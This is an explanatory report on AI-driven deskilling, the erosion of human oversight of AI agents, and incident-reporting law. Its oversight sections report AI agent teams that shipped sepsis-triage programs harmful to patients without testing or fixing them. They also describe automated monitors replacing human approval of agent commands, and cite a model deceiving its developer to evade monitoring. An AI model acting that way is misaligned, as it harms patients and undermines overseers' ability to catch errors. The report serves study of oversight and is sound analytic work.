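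*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change to 22.4% in 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

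But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the patients may have been different. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for American gastroenterologists, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* that factors other than AI might explain the result.

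Some of the study's figures add to the doubt. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The gap could be chance, but a lower rate would be surprising if the software helps as much as most trials suggest and the patients were similar. The fall in detection without the software was also very uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. It's hard to see why AI would deskill women so much more. Perhaps the women had unusually high rates in the months before the software arrived and then returned to normal. The doctors also found just as many *advanced* adenomas per patient as before, so they don't seem to have missed more of the most worrying growths.

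Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation of the fall. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they suggest that doctors with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. The explanation fits this fall poorly, because a doctor who exposes more of the bowel should find more adenomas, though reallocation may well happen in some jobs. The Polish team replied to this letter and other critics that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

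Two other studies did not find deskilling. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. The study and the Polish one are more comparable than they may seem, because doctors in both kept moving between AI and unaided work. But over three years, doctors may also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

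*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors in Norway performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than patients with adenomas. Doctors can record polyps of this size without waiting for laboratory results.

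| Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | On days between AI days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | After giving up AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | After giving up AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed by more than chance could explain. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI, but the study is too small to establish this. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish one, to a rise of about two. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

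*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So AI may make doctors worse at working without it, but the evidence is weak, and there is no good evidence yet that the loss lasts after they stop using it.

### Do beginners fail to learn?

The evidence for never-skilling is somewhat stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task using a programming library new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, versus 67% for those without, and were not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code did badly.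 But the developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

Grace Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. People who had about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension did worse once the AI was taken away, and were more likely to give up, than people who had never had it. The loss of persistence is worrying if it lasts, because relearning a skill takes persistence. But ten minutes is too short to lose much skill, so the experiments probably measured a change in motivation, which a night's sleep might have reversed.

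Medical trainees provide some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI to doctors who had learned it conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Still, it is plausible that software that points out polyps teaches beginners to recognize them, whereas software that writes a program gives beginners little reason to read the code.

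These results suggest that people learn less when AI does the part of a task that they would have learned from, and that they can avoid much of the loss by using AI differently. None of the experiments followed people for years or tested whether they could catch up.

### A model of permanent loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that the loss can become practically irreversible. Their model has two equations. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of their work that they delegate to AI:

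change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first part of the top equation describes learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone to start learning with no skill. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a rate β on the work that people delegate.

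In the bottom equation, K is how capable the AI is compared with an expert. People delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to that gap. The δ term adds social pressure to delegate when others do.

When K is below 1, this system has two stable outcomes. Either people keep their skill and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no skill. Like the polluted lakes, the system shows hysteresis, so making the AI slightly worse again would not bring the skill back.

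Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps. With K below 0.80, people kept more than 80% of full skill. They kept 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. Because skill falls most steeply around 0.85, the researchers call this the critical threshold. They estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on four professional and academic tests by human experts' scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so if the researchers are right, AI had passed the threshold by March 2023.

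However, in the paper's equations, the skilled outcome disappears only when K reaches 1, not at 0.85. The lower figure comes from the simulation, where random variation can push people into dependence earlier. It also depends on the simulated people starting with about 80% of full skill and delegating 10% of their work. In another of the paper's diagrams, people who start with 95% skill and delegate 2% keep nearly all their skill until K is close to 1. A profession that was highly skilled when AI arrived might therefore keep its skills at values of K well above 0.85, while one that was already struggling might lose them at lower values.

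The model also rests on little data. For each of four fields, the researchers took a single reported decline and calculated the forgetting rate that would produce it, so the model would have fitted any decline. One of the four is the Polish colonoscopy result, which they used despite its problems. Another comes from a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed a simulator test of awareness. The researchers treat that failure rate as a 38% loss of skill.

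Park and colleagues also fitted the top equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but nearly all the data are older than ChatGPT, many other things affect school results, and a gradual decline can't show whether a sudden drop would follow. They accept this last point and describe the threshold as a hypothesis from the model.

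### How long would relearning take?

The claim that lost skills cannot be recovered is false under the model's own assumptions. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that people with no skill would start relearning at a rate of αε, so recovery should take about 1/(αε). With ε at 0.01, that is 100/α, or 2,000 steps at the value of α in their simulations.

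This calculation assumes that people go on learning as slowly as they did on the first day. In the equation they speed up, because skill helps them to learn. By the time they have 10% of full skill, they are learning about ten times as fast as at the start. With the AI gone, D is zero, and solving the top equation gives the time that people need to get from no skill to any level H:

time = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

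For half of full skill, this comes to about 4.6/α, or 92 steps, which is less than a twentieth of the time they claim. A separate analysis in their supplement gives 77.8 steps, as the equation predicts for people who start with 1% of full skill instead of none.

In the model, if people delegate everything, their skill falls from 100% to 1% in about 154 steps at the simulation's usual forgetting rate. If they then practise without AI, they are back at 90% after about 121 steps. So if a society took ten years to lose almost all of a skill, it would need roughly eight years to get most of it back. This loss is recoverable by the standard that a realistic effort can restore what people have lost, but eight years of half-trained doctors would be terrible, and the society might badly need the skill in the first week.

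In the model, skill stays near zero because people keep delegating. While the AI is better than they are, anyone who tries to work unaided does worse and has a reason to go back to it. Once they delegate everything, they get no practice and learn nothing. Their incentives keep them delegating, but people can change those incentives with rules, exams or pay. They may not want to while the AI works well, so there is good reason to doubt that they will act in time, but little reason to think they couldn't relearn the skill.

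However, the model's assumption that ε never changes is too optimistic, because it means there is always some way to start again. Starting again takes teachers, books or examples to copy. If the last people who understood something die without passing it on, ε could fall to zero, and no amount of practice would help.

### How much practice would be enough?

A society could also avoid the problem by making people practise. Park and colleagues claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve the majority of human skill. Their own results for an AI system with K at 0.9 don't support that:

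| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Skill they keep |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 16% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 40% | 53% |

Requiring people to do 20% of their work without AI nearly doubles the skill they keep, but it leaves them with less than a third of full skill. They need to do 40% without AI to keep more than half, and an organisation that required this would give up a large part of AI's benefit.

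The right amount of practice probably differs a great deal between skills. If people always do a share p of the work themselves, the top equation, ignoring ε, settles at:

H = 1 − (β/α) × (1 − p)/p

If people forget a skill a twentieth as fast as they learn it, 20% practice maintains 80% of full skill, but if they forget it a quarter as fast, the same practice maintains almost nothing. The simulations include other features, such as tasks that AI can't do, and show less skill loss than the formula behind these figures. Any rule for how much to practice therefore depends on the ratio of forgetting to learning, which nobody has measured properly for any of the skills in question. Park and colleagues assume a learning rate, using 1 when they estimate forgetting and 0.05 when they simulate.

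The colonoscopy centres offer a rough check on the model. After the software arrived, Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused their detection rate to fall by a fifth, it did so even though they practised without it far more than 20% of the time. If something else caused the fall, one of the model's four forgetting rates has no basis. Either way, a hospital should not assume that one AI-free day a week is enough to preserve its doctors' skills.

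Regular unaided work would still be useful as a test. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and record how well doctors perform with and without it. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. If its doctors were losing a skill, a hospital that ran these tests would find out while some of them could still teach it. The results would also show whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes, since people who can't do a task are usually poor at supervising it.

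### Could a whole community stop learning?

Even people who are willing to relearn a skill need something to learn from. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI could reduce the knowledge a community shares. They assume that good decisions take both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what is wrong with this patient. People usually learn both at once, but mainly to solve their own problem, and what they add to general knowledge is a by-product.

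Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon fixing a strange bug and posts the solution on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Thousands of others may benefit. If an AI assistant fixes the bug in a minute, the programmer is better off but has nothing to post. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow has fallen because people ask AI instead.

Their first key equation describes how shared knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next:

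1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much their effort adds. The term Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime, which makes old knowledge less accurate.

Suppose Σ² is 1/12 and people's learning adds 1 unit per period. Shared knowledge then stays at 3, because 1/(3 + 1) + 1/12 = 1/3. If people put in half as much effort, it falls to about 2.2. If they stop learning, it falls toward zero.

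The other key equation determines how much effort people choose to make:

eᵃ⁻¹ = Δ × G(X) × μ × g(s + μe + τ)

The left side is the burden of a little more effort, and the right side is what a person gains from it. Δ is the value of getting both the general and the particular part of a decision right, and G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right. g is how much a little more information about one's own case would help. g shrinks as people know more, whether from what they knew at the start (s), their own effort (μe) or AI advice of accuracy τ.

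More accurate AI advice therefore reduces effort, and so does a fall in shared knowledge. When X falls from 3 towards 2.2, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, so people make even less effort and X falls further.

Whether the decline becomes a collapse depends on how sharply people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point, and a community whose shared knowledge falls below it eventually loses all of that knowledge. Once AI advice is accurate enough, this happens to every such community, however much knowledge it starts with. If people respond less sharply, knowledge still declines as AI improves, but there is no tipping point.

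Four is very high, since economists usually find that a 1% change in pay changes working hours by less than 1%. Learning may respond more strongly than work, because it's easy to skip and others may not notice for years. But the paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the response, so the case for a tipping point is weak, though the case for a gradual decline is better.

The proposed remedy is also hard to accept. The model implies that regulators could do good by deliberately making AI advice less accurate or, in a bad case, by withholding it entirely until people have rebuilt their shared knowledge. A hospital would then give today's patients worse advice for the sake of later ones. In the same model, better ways of sharing what people learn always help and make collapse less likely. Paying experts to write up what they find seems like a much better first step.

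### Who would keep the knowledge alive?

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and learns only to solve their own problem. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins objects that real communities contain several generations at once. Older people often work mainly to pass on what they know, as grandmothers do in the anthropological research that Robbins draws on. A retired surgeon who teaches students does so to pass on knowledge, so an AI system that gives quick answers about patients gives the surgeon no reason to stop teaching.

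In the equations, such people add to shared knowledge even when nobody else makes any effort, so that knowledge can't fall to zero. This is a good objection to complete collapse, but a small contribution maintains only a little knowledge. In the earlier example, if experts add 0.1 units per period and everyone else stops learning, knowledge settles at about 1 unit, a third of its original level.

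Experts also have to be trained. Today's senior surgeons did a lot of routine surgery as trainees, and if AI takes over that work, there may be far fewer surgeons with their experience in thirty years. Robbins mentions research on this problem but mostly assumes the older generation of experts will be there. The objection is strongest for the next few decades, which is also when a society could most easily record what its experts know and train successors.

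AI itself could maintain shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by adding the knowledge that AI produces to what people produce. If AI adds 1 unit per period in the example, shared knowledge stays at 3 even if people stop learning altogether. Their warning therefore depends on AI adding fairly little. They think this assumption is reasonable where checking an answer is slow or expensive, but they make an exception for fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

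The exception now looks large, because in 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, often with versions that proof-checking software could verify. In mathematics, at least, it's no longer plausible that new knowledge would stop appearing if people made less effort.

But a proof can exist without people understanding it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They were criticising AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark and did not measure any loss of skill. Their distinction is still relevant to skill loss, because people can't easily check, teach or extend a theorem they don't understand.

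People can turn such proofs into human knowledge. In November 2026, AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had since gone through the proof and understood it. They could because they had spent years learning the subject. If nobody did that any more, AI would keep proving theorems, but fewer and fewer people could follow them.

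The exception applies less to most of the skills that courts, hospitals and governments depend on, because no software can prove that an official judged a claim fairly or that a lawyer asked a witness the right question. AI may well produce useful knowledge about such work too, but someone has to be able to tell whether that knowledge is right.

### Fogbank

The United States once lost and later recovered the ability to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. These include the W76, which the navy carries on its submarines. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making Fogbank around 1989. In 2000 the government began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that, by the time planning began, the agency responsible no longer knew how to make the material because it had kept few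 records of the process and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left.

Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the process from the available records, but the material did not come out right. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2009) traces the problem to an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The impurity turned out to be essential, and modern cleaning methods were removing it. The original workers had never known that it mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew, or interviews with all of them, would have left it out.

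The engineers were making Fogbank again by 2008, after the agency spent $69 million on the production problems and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year. This is encouraging, because they recovered a process that nobody had ever fully understood. The recovery took less than a decade, which is closer to the corrected calculation from Park and colleagues' equation than to their estimate of centuries.

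The engineers had several advantages, though. They only had to relearn how to make one material, not recover the skills of a whole profession. They had a large budget and plenty of colleagues with related skills. They could also test whether a new batch was right, and the existing warheads still contained the original material. A hospital whose AI system failed would have much less time to recover lost skills, because patients would need care that day.

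They also had a reason to relearn the process, because the government had decided it needed Fogbank and had no other source. An organisation with a reliable AI system has no need to relearn a skill until the system fails or someone discovers that it has been wrong. By then, the people who could have taught the skill may be gone.

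## Is human oversight of AI being lost piece by piece?

Human oversight of AI is people's practical ability to understand, check and overrule what a system does. Repairing harm usually depends on it, because people rarely correct mistakes nobody has noticed. A law can require an official to review every decision, but it can't ensure that the official can still tell a good decision from a bad one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes this as the difference between formal and effective oversight. European data protection law, for example, restricts decisions made by machines alone, and regulators insist that token human review is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to judge when to do so. Without practice, reviewers can lose that knowledge while keeping their formal authority.

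### How it could happen without breaking a rule

Suppose the law requires an official to review every decision in a benefits office. Each official reviews 14 claims a day and spends half an hour on each. Then an AI system starts drafting the decisions, and the office handles ten times as many claims with the same staff, which leaves officials three minutes for each claim. Reading a file takes longer than that, so they read the system's summary instead.

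The system gets only one claim in 200 wrong. An official who still catches half of its mistakes will find about one every three days, or one per 20 hours of reviewing. Managers reasonably wonder whether the reviewing is worth paying for. They change the software so that it approves every claim at the end of the day unless an official objects. Officials can still object to any claim, so the managers think this satisfies the law. Ten years later the experienced officials have retired, and their replacements have never decided a claim themselves.

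Each step saves money, and nobody chose to abolish oversight. Counting corrections would not reveal the loss either. An official would find one mistake every three days whether they caught half the mistakes of a system that gets 1 claim in 200 wrong or a tenth of the mistakes of a system that gets 1 in 40 wrong. So the rate at which people override AI, one of the warning signs RAND suggests tracking, is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the AI made.

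Managers could reverse most of these steps within months by hiring reviewers or switching off automatic approval. The last step would take much longer because the office would first have to train people to decide claims. Cost is an obstacle at every step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close supervision can defeat the purpose of using a system that works by itself.

### How many mistakes do people catch?

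*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The best recent measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding *agent* (an AI system that takes actions such as editing files and running commands). By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of automation bias, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

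Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic swapped one ordinary request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look bad. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But if boredom made the testers careless, it could do the same to an official reviewing the hundredth claim of the day.

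But when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

Other measurements vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In older flight-simulator studies cited by the World Economic Forum, error rates reached about 55% even when people had the information they needed to catch the problem. These figures come from very different tasks, so they don't give a single rate for human oversight in general. Automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and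 an organisation can change all three.

### Do experienced users stop paying attention?

If familiarity erodes oversight, experienced users should supervise AI less than new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code before the automated check became the default. Newer users let Claude work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

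But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and it is evidence against a simple decline in oversight. However, someone who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once they give up approvals, they have to interrupt instead, so interruptions will rise even if they are no more attentive than before. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work, but they might still miss a harmful action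 that looks like progress.

Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

More worryingly, on the service that other companies use to build products on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Mistakes on the most complex tasks are probably the hardest to see. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, so someone who noticed a mistake could usually still undo it.

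### What has happened to code review?

Programmers have long checked each other's work, so software is a good place to look for a decline in human oversight. On GitHub, a website for sharing code, programmers propose a change to a project by submitting a *pull request*, which others can review before the project's maintainers accept it.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Projects differ greatly in how much they review anything, so these figures alone don't show that oversight has collapsed. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, the study's figures imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

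In those reviews, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on human work. A reviewer can give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so.

One study, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found an encouraging trend. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written code changes that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the usual rate for human-written changes, about 14%. Programmers seem to have trusted agents too much at first and then corrected themselves in under a year.

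But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Their own results depend on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. For 40% of agent-written changes, that developer was the only person who examined the change, about twice the share for human-written ones.

None of this shows whether a review that once took thirty minutes now takes three. A project could review every change but do it poorly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, so reviewers may have much more to read.

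### Why do more reviewers not always help?

Adding more reviewers can fail as a remedy because responsibility can get lost among them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

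A single agent usually made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another task.

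In the sepsis task, much of the problem was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for about 84% of the gap in that task, but much less in the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the time. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work.

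Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks designed to force a conflict, but the idea came from research showing that people are often slower to help in an emergency when others are present. In the benefits office, one official might check incomes and another might check addresses, each assuming that someone else will notice if the system is rejecting every claim from one town. Adding a third official with the same narrow job wouldn't solve this problem.

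### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users have to do their own jobs, follow what the agent is doing and judge each request for approval. After enough requests, users stop reading closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also lose skill because they do less of the underlying work.

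The last step could make the decline reinforce itself. Developers often train AI on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour answers like that, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Oversight would then resemble the office whose errors spoiled the files it needed to correct errors.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test supports approval fatigue, but the colonoscopy studies give only weak support for loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Sharma and colleagues found that a training signal based on people's preferences did not make disempowering answers much worse, which is a reason to doubt that the loop is strong, at least in chatbots.

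Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The recovery in code review is some evidence for the objection, because programmers adapted while agents were improving.

The paper's practical suggestions are useful even if its argument is too pessimistic. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's, or review related actions together. Organisations could also plant errors and count how many are caught. If the benefits office planted 20 wrong decisions a month and officials found three, managers would know that officials were catching about 15% of such mistakes, however rarely they overrode the system. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers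 could misuse the results.

### Does AI monitoring replace human oversight or move it up a level?

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans have used an automated check by default. It blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest go ahead. Anthropic tried it on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to testers:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
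|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised this to 943. On these figures, users lose almost no safety when they stop approving each command.

AI is not yet a good substitute for people in every kind of review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. It also found that AI reviewers' comments were often of little use. Some of the AI-reviewed pull requests may have failed because no person cared enough to look at them.

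People can still oversee an AI system through the automated check, perhaps better than before, if they decide what it should block, measure how often it fails and can replace it. But the check has replaced them if they know how well it works only from its own reports. Anthropic's staff compared the check's performance with people's before relying on it. Most users can't make that comparison, so oversight has moved from many developers to a few employees of one company.

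When an automated check replaces developers' approval of commands, there may be far fewer harms in total, but they are more likely to happen together. A developer who approves a bad command damages one project, and different developers miss different things, whereas any blind spot in an automated check is present in every project that uses it. When the check blocks too many actions in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and by then the user may be badly out of practice at reviewing commands.

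Companies are also adding high-level human oversight. In December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

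Auditors can test whether a company's automated monitoring works, which ordinary users can't do. But audits can become a formality if the auditors lack access, expertise or the power to make the company act on what they find. Auditors examine the companies that build AI, so they won't notice if a benefits office gives its officials three minutes per claim.

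## Why does classifying harm incident by incident miss the build-up?

*Per-incident classification* records harm one event at a time and grades each event by its severity. This works well for a car crash but badly for harm that accumulates, because the total can become very large without any single event that an official would grade as serious. Incident reports could reveal a benefits office that rushes its reviews, but only if something happens there that somebody has to report.

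### What the laws count

*California SB 53* (2025), a law for companies that train the most advanced AI models, is the clearest example. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

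Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Some incidents qualify with far fewer than 50 casualties. For example, a loss of control that injures one person qualifies, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But the law still applies its criteria to single events.

The European Union's AI Act also classifies harm by individual event. It defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025) that results in a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold for rights breaches is fairly low, so an AI system's unlawful discrimination against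 one family might qualify.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident more broadly, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to communities. It uses the same phrase to define serious incidents, so that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. It also defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. These definitions allow for accumulation, but someone still has to notice that the events form a series.

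The OECD's definition creates no duty to report. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires reporting for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit. It has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The EU postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A company that sells AI to a benefits office therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 yet.

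Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the postponement did not affect this duty.

| What counts | Who must report it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's "critical safety incident" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | In force |
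| EU "serious incident" involving a high-risk system | Companies that supply the system | Little or no practical effect until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| EU "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | In force |
| OECD "AI incident" | Nobody | A definition for governments to adopt if they wish |

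### Small events and closed files

A severity floor excludes small events, whatever they add up to. Suppose AI agents acting without supervision steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but each theft is only 1/50,000 of the threshold. A lawyer could argue that all the thefts are one incident, since the law does not define "single incident". That would be much harder to argue if the thefts involved several companies' models over several years.

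California's law also covers only models above a certain size. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied reported AI incidents and found that harm so far has correlated only weakly with a model's capability. Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems that the law doesn't cover.

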